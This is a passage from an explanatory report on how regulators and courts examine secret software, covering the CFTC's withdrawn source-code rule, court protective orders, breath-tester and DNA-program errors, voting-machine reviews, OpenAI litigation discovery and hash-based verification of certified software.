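The result therefore depended on how much the team could check and where it chose to look, just as AECL's failure to reproduce the Therac-25's fault depended on how fast its engineers typed. The team's result was reasonable evidence against a common or obvious defect, but much weaker against a rare one. NHTSA could have used it to decide that the recalls had dealt with the main known causes, but it did not support LaHood's claim that no electronic cause existed.

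A regulator reading such a report also needs to know which facts the examiners checked and which they accepted from the manufacturer. According to Barr, NASA relied on Toyota's claims that the memory had error correction and that stack use was 41%. If he is right, both claims were wrong, and reading more of the throttle code would not necessarily have corrected either.

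## The CFTC's withdrawn demand for trading firms' source code

NASA and the plaintiffs' experts read Toyota's throttle code only after years of complaints led to lawsuits and a study requested by Congress. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed a standing right to inspect trading firms' source code without a subpoena. The firms and one of the agency's commissioners opposed the proposal. It never took effect, and the CFTC formally withdrew it in 2020.

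### From trading pits to programs

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat or a basket of shares, at a set price on a later date. Traders used to make these deals face to face in a pit, and paper tickets recorded the time only to the nearest minute. By 2014 more than 95% of trading on US futures exchanges was electronic, according to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015). Trades with a program on at least one side made up over 60% of the volume.

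A faulty program could now disrupt a market before anyone had time to react. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a program that took no account of price or time kept sending orders as prices moved far outside their usual range. Within 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their starting levels, and the authorities later cancelled them. In 2011 the Bombay Stock Exchange cancelled a day's derivatives trading because of one member's flawed algorithm. In 2012 a botched software update cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

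Most of the CFTC's proposed remedy, known as Regulation AT, dealt with trading safeguards rather than code inspection. It would have required trading firms, their brokers and the exchanges to install controls, such as a cap on how many orders a program could send in a given time. Firms would also have had to test their programs against past market data and have trained staff monitor them, with authority to switch them off.

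### One item in Rule 1.81

Proposed Rule 1.81 would have required a firm's procedures for developing trading software to include, among other things, a repository of all the source code the firm used in live trading. The repository would have had to record who made each material change, when, and why.

The item ended with a cross-reference to Regulation 1.31, the CFTC's general rule on business records. The National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading* notes that firms must keep such records "open to inspection by any representative" of the CFTC or the Justice Department and produce them promptly. That sentence in the item would therefore have applied the same inspection rules to a firm's trading algorithms as to its ordinary business records.

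Until then, the agency could obtain source code only by subpoena, which a firm could challenge, according to Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016). Firms could often negotiate the conditions under which they released the code and the agency held it, according to WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015).

WatersTechnology's *CFTC Chief Counsel Petal Walker Discusses Reg AT's Source Code Proposal* estimated that 90 to 95% of the rule had at least a fair amount of support, but said critics had universally condemned the source-code item. This slightly overstates the opposition, because Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the item "the most important and effective provision in the proposed rule" and argued that regulators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm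 from market data alone.

The CFTC replied that many critics had misunderstood the proposal, because it had never intended to collect the code in a government database and firms would have kept their own repositories. That addressed the fear of a central database, but the critics who objected to inspection without a subpoena had understood the proposal correctly.

### The special call

The CFTC's revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (November 2016), removed source code from the general records rule. It also added a minimum trading volume, which cut the number of firms covered to about 120. The agency had estimated that its original proposal would cover 420, and some firms had predicted thousands.

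These firms would have had to keep their source code, any records of changes to it and their programs' log files for five years. CFTC staff conducting an enforcement investigation would still have needed a subpoena. For market oversight, the proposal created a "special call", which would have worked as follows:

1. Staff in the Division of Market Oversight decide that they need to see a firm's code, for example after an unexplained price collapse.
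2. The commissioners vote on the request. Staff cannot approve it themselves.
3. The division's director sends the call and can specify how staff will see the code. They might read it at the firm's offices or on computers with no network connection, or the firm might transfer it to secure CFTC systems.

The new definition of source code included settings such as limits on the size and price of orders, which are equivalent to a carmaker's calibration constants. An examiner would therefore have received both the code and the numbers that control it. The agency added log files after traders said at a public meeting in June 2016 that code alone would not explain a program's behaviour. A representative of the trading firm KCG said its own staff would look at the logs first.

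The new text was weaker in one respect. The 2015 version required a history of changes, but the 2016 version required firms to keep one only if they already produced it in the ordinary course of business.

The commissioners approved the revised proposal for public comment on 4 November 2016 by two votes to one, with J. Christopher Giancarlo dissenting. Giancarlo (2016) wrote in his *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* that the CFTC could already obtain source code by subpoena, so the real issue was whether the code's owners had "any say in the matter". A firm that receives a subpoena can contest its scope, timing and manner of disclosure. Giancarlo argued that a special call would remove that opportunity, and that a vote of the commissioners was no substitute because it left the decision entirely with the agency.

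He also pointed out that nothing in the rule would stop oversight staff from passing code to the enforcement division, which could then read it without a subpoena. The agency had justified the special call by distinguishing oversight from enforcement, but had not proposed a barrier between the two.

### Withdrawal and three principles

In 2017, with Giancarlo now in charge, the CFTC's leadership declared the source-code provision dead. The proposal remained formally pending until June 2020, when the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw all of Regulation AT. According to the withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2020), the CFTC decided not to pursue any proposal that would compel firms to disclose source code without a subpoena. It does not appear to have revived the idea since.

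Heath Tarbert, the chairman in 2020, objected to the rest of Regulation AT because its list of required safeguards dated from 2015 and would not have changed with the technology. His alternative was three principles for exchanges:

- An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions caused by electronic trading.
- It must apply risk controls to every electronic order before the trade takes place.
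- It must promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption.

The CFTC finalized the principles that December. They regulate trading firms only indirectly, through the exchanges, and do not mention source code. Tarbert thought exchanges understood the risks better than the agency did and had their own reasons to control them. Rostin Behnam, one of the two commissioners who opposed the withdrawal, replied that the exchanges already did what the principles required. He noted that the new rule was three sentences long, while Regulation AT had filled more than six pages.

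Dan Berkovitz, the other opponent, conceded that parts of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far" but wanted the agency to keep working on the rest. The duty to preserve code was one part worth saving. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, had opposed inspection without a subpoena but supported a rule requiring firms to keep their source code and a record of changes. The Alternative Investment Management Association, another industry group, took a similar position.

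Preservation matters because a subpoena can produce only what a firm still has. Firms change trading programs often, and an investigator who arrives two years after a disruption needs the version that was running at the time. A firm that expects an investigation can commit a crime by destroying evidence, but a firm that routinely overwrites old versions before anyone asks questions may not have done anything wrong. The CFTC could have kept the requirement to preserve source code and left access to the subpoena process. It would have gotten less than it wanted, but would have faced much weaker opposition.

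### Was the subpoena enough?

Giancarlo had a good answer to the claim that the agency needed a faster route than a subpoena. A special call also required a vote of the commissioners, so it would not start sooner. A firm might delay a subpoena by challenging it, but the CFTC did not show that such challenges had held up its work.

The agency's better argument was that it typically issues subpoenas when investigating a possible violation of the law, but a market can collapse without anyone having broken the law. The Flash Crash program was badly designed, which is not in itself an offence. To understand such an event, a regulator needs to see code from several firms, most of which it does not suspect of anything. Giancarlo thought administrative subpoenas were easy enough to obtain for this purpose too. If he was right, the special call would have done little for the agency except remove the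 firms' chance to object.

Giancarlo expected firms to challenge the rule as an unconstitutional search. They could have cited *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a city law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court held that a business must have an opportunity to contest such a demand before a neutral decision-maker, and mentioned administrative subpoenas as an acceptable method. The special call gave firms no opportunity to contest a demand in this way.

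The CFTC could have replied that federal law already requires the businesses it registers to open their books to inspection. The Supreme Court also allows more intrusive inspections in a few closely regulated industries. But many of the traders had never registered with the agency, and Regulation AT would have made them register partly so that the agency could impose these duties. No court ruled on the question. Nevada can demand a slot machine's code because nobody may sell the machine there without a licence, whereas these firms had been trading lawfully without one.

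Trading firms feared that their code, often their most valuable asset, would leak from the CFTC. Giancarlo listed recent breaches at federal agencies, including the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. He added that the CFTC had inadvertently disclosed confidential information through its existing special-call process.

Giancarlo proposed that the rule should limit the agency to reading code at the owner's premises or on computers with no internet connection, and require it to return the code afterwards. The CFTC had already named the first two as options in its explanation of the proposal but had not written them into the rule, so the two sides held similar positions. California's voting-machine reviewers had worked under similar restrictions in 2007. Code can also leak after the agency obtains it by subpoena, the route Giancarlo supported, so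 his evidence justified strict handling rules for both routes more than it justified choosing one over the other.

Several firms told the CFTC that it lacked the staff to understand their programs. They may have been right, but the agency could have hired outside experts, as California and NHTSA did. A harder problem is that a disruption may come from several programs that each look reasonable alone but react to one another, and reading one firm's code would not reveal that. The log files would have helped, since they show what each program did and in what order.

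Some firms use trading programs bought from outside suppliers. The 2016 proposal would have made these firms responsible for producing the suppliers' source code, which they might never have seen. Giancarlo pointed out that suppliers had already said they would not hand it over. Toyota was in the same position with the monitor chip in its engine computer, because the chip's code belonged to Denso.

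### Coscia's decoy orders

Existing powers were enough to convict Michael Coscia, a trader who made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks of 2011. A federal jury found him guilty in November 2015, weeks before the CFTC published Regulation AT. His offences included spoofing, which US law defines as placing an order intending to cancel it before anyone can trade against it.

Suppose that buyers in a market are offering 100 for a contract and sellers are asking 102. In simplified form, with invented numbers, a spoofing program might do this:

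```
place an order to sell 5 contracts at 102
place orders to buy 200 contracts at 101
when the 5 are sold, or any of the 200 starts to fill,
        or half a second has passed:
    cancel what is left of the 200
```

Other traders see the large orders, conclude that demand is rising, and buy the five contracts at 102. The program then cancels the large orders and reverses the process, offering to sell 200 contracts so that it can buy five back at 100. It earns two on each of the five contracts and can repeat this thousands of times.

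Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, so cancellations alone prove little. An instruction to cancel when one of the large orders starts to fill is more revealing, because a genuine buyer would want it to fill. The program shows that the trader planned the cancellation before placing the order, which market data do not show.

At Coscia's trial, this evidence came largely from Jeremiah Park, the programmer he had hired, who testified to designing the software to keep the large orders from being filled. Trading records supported his testimony. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders had been filled, but fewer than 0.1% of his large ones. Coscia received a three-year prison sentence, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

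The case weakens Better Markets' claim that regulators need the code, because trading records and a cooperative witness provided much of the evidence. But Coscia's scheme left a striking pattern in the data, so investigators knew where to look. A subtler program might not raise enough suspicion to prompt a subpoena.

Software can also be poor evidence of intent, as in the case of Jitesh Thakkar. His company wrote a trading program for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing. One function kept Sarao's orders at the back of the queue, where they were less likely to be filled. Prosecutors knew what the function did, but they also had to prove that Thakkar meant to help with a crime. In 2019 a judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

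### Descriptions instead of code in Europe

European Union law takes a middle course. Under MiFID II, a directive on financial markets that has applied since January 2018, a firm that uses algorithms to trade must notify its national regulator. The regulator can then require the firm, regularly or whenever the regulator chooses, to describe its strategies, the limits it sets on them, its main risk controls and its testing. It can also request further information at any time. When the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, it noted that the technical standards European regulators drafted in 2015 also required firms to record every material change to their software, including who made it and who approved it.

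This lets European regulators ask questions before anything has gone wrong, without taking a firm's most valuable secret. It should work reasonably well against honest mistakes. An accurate one-page description of the Flash Crash program would have shown that it ignored price, and a regulator could have asked why.

Relying on a firm's description of its software is weaker against deliberate misconduct because the firm writes the description itself, as Volkswagen did in its applications to the EPA. Coscia probably would not have told a regulator that his large orders were decoys.

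## Source-code review under court protective orders

Trading firms told the CFTC that it could not keep their code safe. Yet US companies that sue each other over software often let the other side's lawyers and experts read their source code. Before a civil trial, each side must give the other the relevant evidence, which in a software dispute can include the program itself. This process is called discovery, and judges issue protective orders to safeguard the code. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, whose district includes Silicon Valley, publishes a template that the two sides can adapt, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*.

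### From the label to the locked room

Suppose that one company accuses another of copying its patented method for compressing video, and hires an engineer to examine the accused program.

The program's owner first labels the code. The template has three levels of secrecy, and the strictest, which is optional, covers source code along with its comments, revision history, formulas and engineering specifications. The accuser's employees can read material at the lowest level if they need it for the case, but neither they nor its in-house lawyers can read the code. Access to the code is limited mainly to outside lawyers, approved experts, the court and support staff. If the accuser disputes a label and the two sides can't settle it by talking, the owner has to ask the judge to keep the label and show why. The code stays secret until the judge decides.

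The engineer then needs approval. The accuser's lawyers must give the owner the engineer's name, résumé and current employer, the names of everyone who has paid for the engineer's professional work in the past five years, and any lawsuits in which the engineer testified. The owner has 14 days to object. If the dispute reaches the judge, the owner must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the accuser's need for this expert. The template also excludes anyone who has ever worked for either company or one of its competitors, which rules out many of the people who know the industry's software best.

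An engineer who reads the code may not help write or amend patent applications on the same technology until two years after the case ends. Otherwise, they could draft a patent that covers the owner's unpublished methods. They may still help a client challenge a patent.

The engineer reads the code during business hours, usually at the office of the owner's lawyers, on a secured computer not connected to the internet or any other computer. The engineer may not copy any of the code onto another device. The owner may watch the whole review, but only to make sure nobody records or removes code.

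The engineer can ask for printouts of limited portions for court filings, expert reports or questioning witnesses, but not just to read the program on paper. The template sets no page limit, although parties often negotiate one. If the owner objects to the amount, the accuser has to convince the judge that it needs the pages. The accuser's lawyers must keep the printouts in a locked area and record the name of everyone who has inspected the code, and they may not scan the printouts.

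If code leaks, the accuser's side must tell the owner immediately and try to recover every copy. The engineer has signed a form, under penalty of perjury, accepting that the court can punish a violation as contempt. The duty of secrecy has no end date, and within 60 days of the end of the case the accuser must return or destroy the material and certify that it has kept none, apart from the lawyers' archive of filings and expert reports.

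People do break these orders. In a patent case between Apple and Samsung in the same district, Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, sent its client an expert report without fully blacking out the confidential terms of Apple's licence with Nokia. In 2014 a magistrate judge ordered the firm to pay Apple's and Nokia's costs of the dispute, about $2 million. The leak involved licence terms rather than code, and reviewing documents in a locked room would not have prevented the redaction mistake that caused it.

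### What the room rules out

The template requires the owner to supply the code in a form the engineer can reasonably search. It doesn't cover compiling the code, running it or installing the engineer's own analysis tools, so all three depend on what the two sides negotiate. An engineer who can't compile the code can't check that it produces the program being sold. The engineer would also need to install tools to run anything like CurveDiff, the program that searched hundreds of engine controllers for Volkswagen's device.

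These limits matter much less in a patent case than in a case about whether a program works correctly, because the patent describes the method that the engineer is looking for. The Champion (2018), a magazine for criminal defence lawyers, argues that a proper review also includes testing the version that customers receive and reading the design and testing documents. It adds that software vendors have often refused such reviews even under a protective order.

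The terms of review can improve under pressure. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) describes reviewers of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, who at first could take notes only with pen and paper. They later won an electronic copy that they could run and test. TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, had been reluctant to allow even the pen-and-paper review. In *United States v. Ellis* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2021), the prosecution relayed to the court that Cybergenetics was not willing to disclose its source code, though the prosecution also attached a proposed protective order.

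Two software companies in a patent suit can each demand the other's code, so both have a reason to agree on workable terms. A criminal defendant has less leverage because they have no code to offer in exchange.

### New Jersey's breath tester

Twenty drivers charged with drunk driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by Draeger. Their case put more than 10,000 prosecutions on hold, according to Claims Journal's *New Jersey High Court to Weigh Alcohol Test Reliability* (2013). Draeger refused to let the drivers see the source code, so the retired judge whom the state's Supreme Court had appointed to hear the evidence relied on black-box tests, in which the machine measured samples of known alcohol concentration. After four months of testimony, he found the Alcotest reliable.

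In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court saw considerable force in the argument that how a machine works matters little if it repeatedly measures known samples correctly. But people's liberty was at stake, so when Draeger asked to join the case in March 2007, after the first findings, the justices used the opportunity to order a review of the code.

In *State v. Chun* (2007), the New Jersey Supreme Court required the defendants to propose and pay for an independent software company to review the source code of Draeger's breath-testing device. If Draeger rejected their choice and the two sides couldn't agree on another, a retired judge would pick the company. The reviewers had 90 days and could consider only whether two versions of the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests.

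The review exposed an error that changed results, which Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, identified in testimony. The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, a sensor that reacts chemically with alcohol. A driver normally gives two samples. If the four readings are too far apart, the machine asks for a third sample, which makes six readings. The programmer had reserved space for only four, so the extra data overwrote the fuel-cell reading from the second sample. The same type of error, a buffer overflow, let viruses into Diebold's voting computers.

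Here is how it could affect a driver, with invented readings:

| Sample | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.081 |

The first sample doesn't agree with the others, so the machine should set it aside and report the lowest remaining reading, 0.079. It drops the third decimal place instead of rounding, which gives 0.07, just under the legal limit of 0.08. Because of the error, the machine skips 0.079 and uses the next lowest reading, 0.081, which it reports as 0.08, at the limit.

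Black-box tests were unlikely to reveal this problem, because a machine that measures the same known sample twice gets nearly the same reading both times and doesn't need a third. Experience in one town suggested that up to 5% of drivers would normally need a third sample. The state had made the problem even harder to find by doubling the permitted difference between readings, which made third samples rarer.

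The programmer admitted the mistake and said he had not corrected it because the lawsuit was still going on. The review was meant to make the results reliable, but the machine kept its known fault while the court studied it.

The other findings were less serious. Draeger had switched off a feature designed to stop the machine after a catastrophic error. Most of the experts thought such an error would freeze the machine rather than produce a false reading, but the court ordered the feature turned back on. The defence also attacked the way the software combines infrared readings as a breath continues. It averages the first two, then averages the result with each new reading, so the last one counts for half. The court accepted this because the end of a breath contains the deepest air from the lungs, which best reflects the alcohol in the blood.

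The defence's expert claimed to have found thousands of programming errors, many concerning old-fashioned style and variables that any part of the program could change. Toyota's critics and NASA later disagreed over the same kind of evidence. The New Jersey court dismissed most of the expert's points as matters of style and wrote that the record left it "confident" that the code's errors had been revealed. That conclusion was too strong, because a 90-day review with a restricted question, like NASA's study of Toyota's throttle, could not rule out rare faults.

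The court published a worksheet for recalculating any result based on three samples, and made the state apply it in every pending case. It ordered the state to have the software corrected and locked so that only Draeger could change it, to print the version number on every report, and to give the public specific notice of future changes. Draeger had to offer training to defence lawyers. The code remained secret, but anyone the error might have affected could learn about the error and have their result checked.

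Getting the state to follow the order was harder. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reports that defence lawyers returned to court five years later, arguing that the state had neither revised the software nor built the required database of results. The court upheld the test again and accepted the database. The next major scandal was about calibration, not the code. Marc Dennis, a police sergeant, was accused of skipping a step when calibrating the machines, and the New Jersey Supreme Court was still dealing with the affected convictions in the 2020s.

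### New York's DNA program

The New York City medical examiner's office, which runs the city's crime laboratory, devised the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret samples containing DNA from several people, and used it in about 1,350 cases from 2011. For more than five years the office refused to show defence experts the code, even under a protective order. According to ProPublica, the state panel that approves DNA methods had not seen the code either when it voted unanimously to recommend FST in 2010.

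FST produced a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed DNA ÷ probability of the evidence if the suspect did not

A ratio of 100 means that the evidence is 100 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not, and a ratio below 1 means that it is less probable. The program calculated a ratio at each of 15 locations in the DNA, called loci, and multiplied the ratios.

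In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni became the first judge to order the laboratory to give FST's code to the defence, in the federal case against Kevin Johnson. Police had found two guns in an apartment where Johnson sometimes stayed, and FST gave a ratio of 156 for the DNA on one and 66 million for the DNA on the other. Caproni's protective order barred the defence's lawyers and experts from sharing or discussing the code.

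Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist working for the defence, found a function that the laboratory had never disclosed. Before multiplying the ratios for each locus, FST added up how common the observed DNA variants at that locus were in each of four population groups. If the total reached 97% in any group, the program ignored the locus. Suppose 14 loci give a combined ratio of 200 and the last gives 0.1, which favours the suspect. The correct result is 20, which the laboratory called "moderate" support for the prosecution. If the program drops the last locus, the result is 200, or "strong" support. Dropping a locus that incriminates the suspect lowers the ratio instead.

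The laboratory had added the function soon after FST went into use in 2011, when staff discovered a problem with its arithmetic. They took the program offline, rewrote parts of it and ran what they called a performance check. They didn't tell the state commission or repeat the full validation study, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. The laboratory held that the change had not affected its method, but slot machine regulators would have required a new certification.

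Outsiders could measure the effect only after the code became public. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, ran FST on the 439 samples from the laboratory's own validation study, with the function on and off. The function dropped data in 104 of them (23.7%). When they compared 40 of the affected samples with the DNA of 700 people who had not contributed to them, the function pushed the results towards wrongly including those people. They found no sign that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage defendants. Adams and two lawyers from public-defence organisations co-wrote the paper, so the team was not neutral, but anyone can download the code and repeat the test.

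Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2019), in *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, reached a more mixed conclusion using their own near-copy of the model. On average, dropping a locus helped the suspect when six DNA variants appeared there and hurt the suspect when five did. It often hurt suspects whose variants were common. Jo-Anne Bright and John Buckleton, who co-wrote the paper, helped to develop STRmix, the program that replaced FST in New York. The two studies agree that the function could move an individual defendant's result in either direction without anyone in the courtroom knowing.

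Caproni lifted the protective order in October 2017 at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code. For the 15 months before that, Adams could not freely discuss what he had found. By then Johnson had pleaded guilty and received a 28-month sentence. His lawyer, Christopher Flood, told the judge that the criticism affected every result FST had ever produced, but most of the people concerned could not read it. The public versions of Adams's affidavits were so heavily redacted that even the laboratory eventually told the judge that the redactions had worsened misunderstandings of its code. It did not oppose lifting the order.

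Laboratories elsewhere still rely on secret programs. Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping on Trial* describes the makers of the most common DNA programs as unwilling to take part in outside reviews of their source code.

### Georgia's voting machines

Georgia voters use Dominion touchscreen devices that print a paper ballot for scanners to read. In *Curling v. Raffensperger*, a lawsuit by voters and campaigners over the security of the state's elections, Judge Amy Totenberg let the plaintiffs' experts test one of the devices in 2020. J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent 12 weeks testing it. Their July 2021 report described several ways to install malicious software, including software that could spread from a county's election computers to all its voting devices. California's reviewers had found a similar weakness in Diebold's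 system in 2007.

Totenberg sealed the report. Other states used the same model, but Halderman could not tell their election officials what was wrong with it. Early in 2022 she let him send the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that warns operators about such flaws. That June CISA published an advisory that listed nine vulnerabilities and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election. Officials elsewhere had waited about 11 months for the warning. A redacted version of the report became public in June 2023, after nearly two years.

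Disclosure did not lead to a quick repair either. Dominion had updated its software by then, but Georgia's Secretary of State decided not to install the update until after the 2024 presidential election. His office considered the attacks unrealistic, as did the research organisation MITRE, which assumed in its study for Dominion that officials kept intruders away from the equipment. That assumption had already failed in January 2021, when a forensics firm working for allies of Donald Trump copied the voting software at the Coffee County elections office. In 2025 Totenberg dismissed the lawsuit because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to sue, so she never ruled on whether the state had to replace the machines.

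Secrecy was better justified in Georgia than in New York. A criminal could use a detailed account of how to infect a voting machine, so it made sense to warn officials first and publish later. Knowing about a flaw in FST's arithmetic would not help anyone break into anything, but the order kept the flaw from defendants, the people who most needed to know about it.

Under the Californian template, an expert's summary of confidential code is also confidential, and the expert may use it only for the lawsuit. An engineer who found a lethal fault in an infusion pump while working on a patent case could not report it to the FDA unless the manufacturer or the judge agreed. A clause allowing experts to report safety defects to the relevant regulator would solve this. Manufacturers would object that it turns every lawsuit into an inspection, and some would fight harder to keep experts out. But the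 regulator could be required to keep the code secret, and the delay in Georgia shows that a report can be held up when the expert has to ask permission after the discovery.

### Training data and search results at OpenAI

Copyright lawsuits have brought these arrangements to AI companies, although the plaintiffs mostly want to see training data, because they need to show that a company copied their books or articles to train its models. In 2024 a group of authors suing OpenAI in California agreed to inspect its training data at a secure location, on a computer without internet access and with recording devices banned. These terms were close to the court's template for source code.

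The New York Times and the Daily News, which sued OpenAI in New York, had more freedom than a reading room allows. OpenAI set up two virtual machines, which are computers simulated by software, where the newspapers' experts could search the training data with their own programs. In a November 2024 letter to the court, the newspapers' lawyers said that they and the experts had spent over 150 hours searching since the start of that month.

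According to the letter, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results stored on one of the machines on 14 November. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but not the folder structure and original file names. Without those, the newspapers couldn't determine from the results where OpenAI had used their articles to build its models. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI denied losing evidence, saying the newspapers had requested a settings change that affected a drive meant only for temporary storage.

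Whoever was right, the dispute exposed a weakness in letting the software's owner control the review room. Rules against copying protect the owner's secrets, but they can also leave the examiners' only record of their findings on the owner's equipment. A protective order could require regular backups, encrypted with a key that the examiners hold and stored with a neutral third party. The owner's data would stay protected, and a mistake by either side would erase hours of work instead of days.

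### Rooms for model weights

The Californian template was written for ordinary programs, and its definition of source code doesn't mention an AI model's weights. If a company marked its weights with the middle label, "attorneys' eyes only", the other side's lawyers could hold a copy in their own secure storage. Few AI companies would accept that, because anyone who stole the file could run the model. The obvious response is to negotiate terms at least as strict as those for source code.

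But a reading room is a poor place to examine weights. A model with 100 billion weights would fill 200 million pages at 500 numbers a page. The examiner has to run the model, which takes specialised processors, and may need to install analysis tools. An order that allowed only reading and searching would give the examiner access to the weights but make them almost useless as evidence. The sandbox in the newspapers' case is a better starting point because it let the experts run programs where the data was stored.

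The newspapers also sought evidence of what ChatGPT had told its users. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026 over OpenAI's privacy objections. These conversations can show whether a model reproduced articles in ordinary use, just as road tests showed what Volkswagen's cars emitted outside the laboratory.

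## Checking that the software in use is the software that was certified

An expert who reads source code in a locked room often can't confirm that customers run the same program. Regulators face this problem too after they certify a product. They approve one version, but drivers, gamblers and voters depend on the version in the machine in front of them. Connecting the two takes several steps:

1. A laboratory reviews the source code.
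2. Someone independent of the manufacturer compiles that source code into a binary, or watches the manufacturer do it. Election officials call this a trusted build.
3. The laboratory computes a hash of each file in the finished program.
4. The manufacturer delivers the program under seals or digital signatures that would reveal tampering.
5. An inspector computes the hashes again on a machine in use and compares them with the laboratory's.

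If one of the first four steps goes wrong, the hashes in the fifth can match even though nobody reviewed the software in the machine.

### A three-digit hash

Suppose the petrol pump's program file is just five numbers: 1, 0, 0, 9, 5. The first three set the litres per pulse (0.0100), and the pump ignores the last two. A dishonest owner changes the third number to 3, so the pump overcharges by 3%, and lowers the fourth from 9 to 6. A checksum that adds up the numbers gives 15 for both files.

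A toy hash does better. It starts with a total of 7. For each number in turn, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the number and keeps the last three digits.

| File | Sum | Running totals | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved: 1, 0, 0, 9, 5 | 15 | 218, 758, 498, 447, 862 | 862 |
| Altered: 1, 0, 3, 6, 5 | 15 | 218, 758, 501, 537, 652 | 652 |

The toy hash has only 1,000 possible values, and its formula is easy to work backwards. If the owner sets the two spare numbers to 12 and 29 instead, the altered file also gives 862. SHA-256, a common hash, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given one.

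### Who watches the build

The Texas Election Code's *Acceptance Testing* section describes hash validation as a way to confirm that a voting system "and its source code" have not been altered. But a binary's hash can be used to check the source code only if someone trustworthy watched the binary being built from that code. Before the federal Election Assistance Commission certifies a voting system, the laboratory must therefore deposit the source code used for the trusted build, the finished program and a detailed description of the computer set-up that produced it.

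An auditor who watches a build on a screen may still miss tampering. Eddie Tipton reportedly slipped his own file into the lottery software while an auditor watched him compile it. An honest company can also lose control of its build. In 2020 attackers planted a program on a build computer at SolarWinds, which sells network-management software. The program swapped in a malicious source file during compilation and then restored the original, so a reviewer of the stored source code would not have found the change. SolarWinds signed the result and shipped it to up to 18,000 customers.

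Reproducible builds make this kind of tampering much easier to detect. Compiling the same source code twice usually gives two slightly different binaries, because the compiler records details such as the time and folder names. If developers remove these differences, anyone with the same source code and tools can produce an identical binary. Several people can then build the program separately and compare hashes, so an attacker would have to corrupt all their computers in the same way to avoid detection. The volunteers who maintain Debian, a free operating system, have made most of its packages reproducible.

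Only people with access to the source code can check secret software by rebuilding it, but a regulator could still ask two laboratories to build the program independently. Both would get the same bad binary if they used a compiler with the hidden back door that Ken Thompson described. In 2009 David A. Wheeler published a test for that case. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and checks whether the second result is identical to the suspect compiler's binary.

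### Uncertified versions in California

When nobody checks machines after delivery, uncertified software can go into use, as it did in California counties that used Diebold voting equipment. According to *Report on the use of uncertified software in California voting machines* (Alexander, 2003), state auditors reported in December 2003 that all 17 of these counties had some software or firmware that the state had not certified. The latest certified version of GEMS, the program that ran the counties' election computers, was 117.17, but counties were using versions from 117.20 to 118.18.02. Los Angeles, Trinity and Lassen counties had versions without federal approval.

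The discovery began with a single county, Alameda, and Alexander wrote that no one had known how widespread the problem was. The audit only needed to compare version numbers, not examine any code, but it would have missed a program that someone had altered without changing its version number.

A California state staff report concluded in April 2004 that Diebold's conduct had jeopardised the March primary, according to a summary in *Voting Machine Mess-up Du Jour* (2004), a page by the campaign group VotersUnite. On 30 April Kevin Shelley, then Secretary of State, withdrew approval of electronic voting machines throughout the state. The Los Angeles Times' *State Blocks Digital Voting* reports that he banned Diebold's newest touchscreen in four counties and let ten other counties reapply if they met 23 conditions, including releasing the software code to the state. Shelley also accused Diebold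 of lying about how close the touchscreen was to federal approval. The company disputed this, though it had apologised for the unapproved software in Alameda.

The problem recurred in California's 2007 review, when the state asked Diebold for a system to inspect. Hoke and Kettyle (2007), in *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System*, compared it with the configuration the state had certified and found numerous differences, including an uncertified component and security settings that were largely disabled. They also found that the security rules Diebold had filed with the federal testing laboratory were considerably stricter than those in its manuals for counties, so a county could have had every certified file and still run the system in a way that nobody had tested.

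### Asking a slot machine for its own hash

The Nevada Gaming Control Board requires a slot machine to verify its control programs whenever someone turns it on, resets the game or opens its door. If a program fails the check, the machine must not run it. If a central server supplies the games, the server must check its own programs at least every 24 hours and keep the results for 90 days. An inspector must also be able to request a check at any time.

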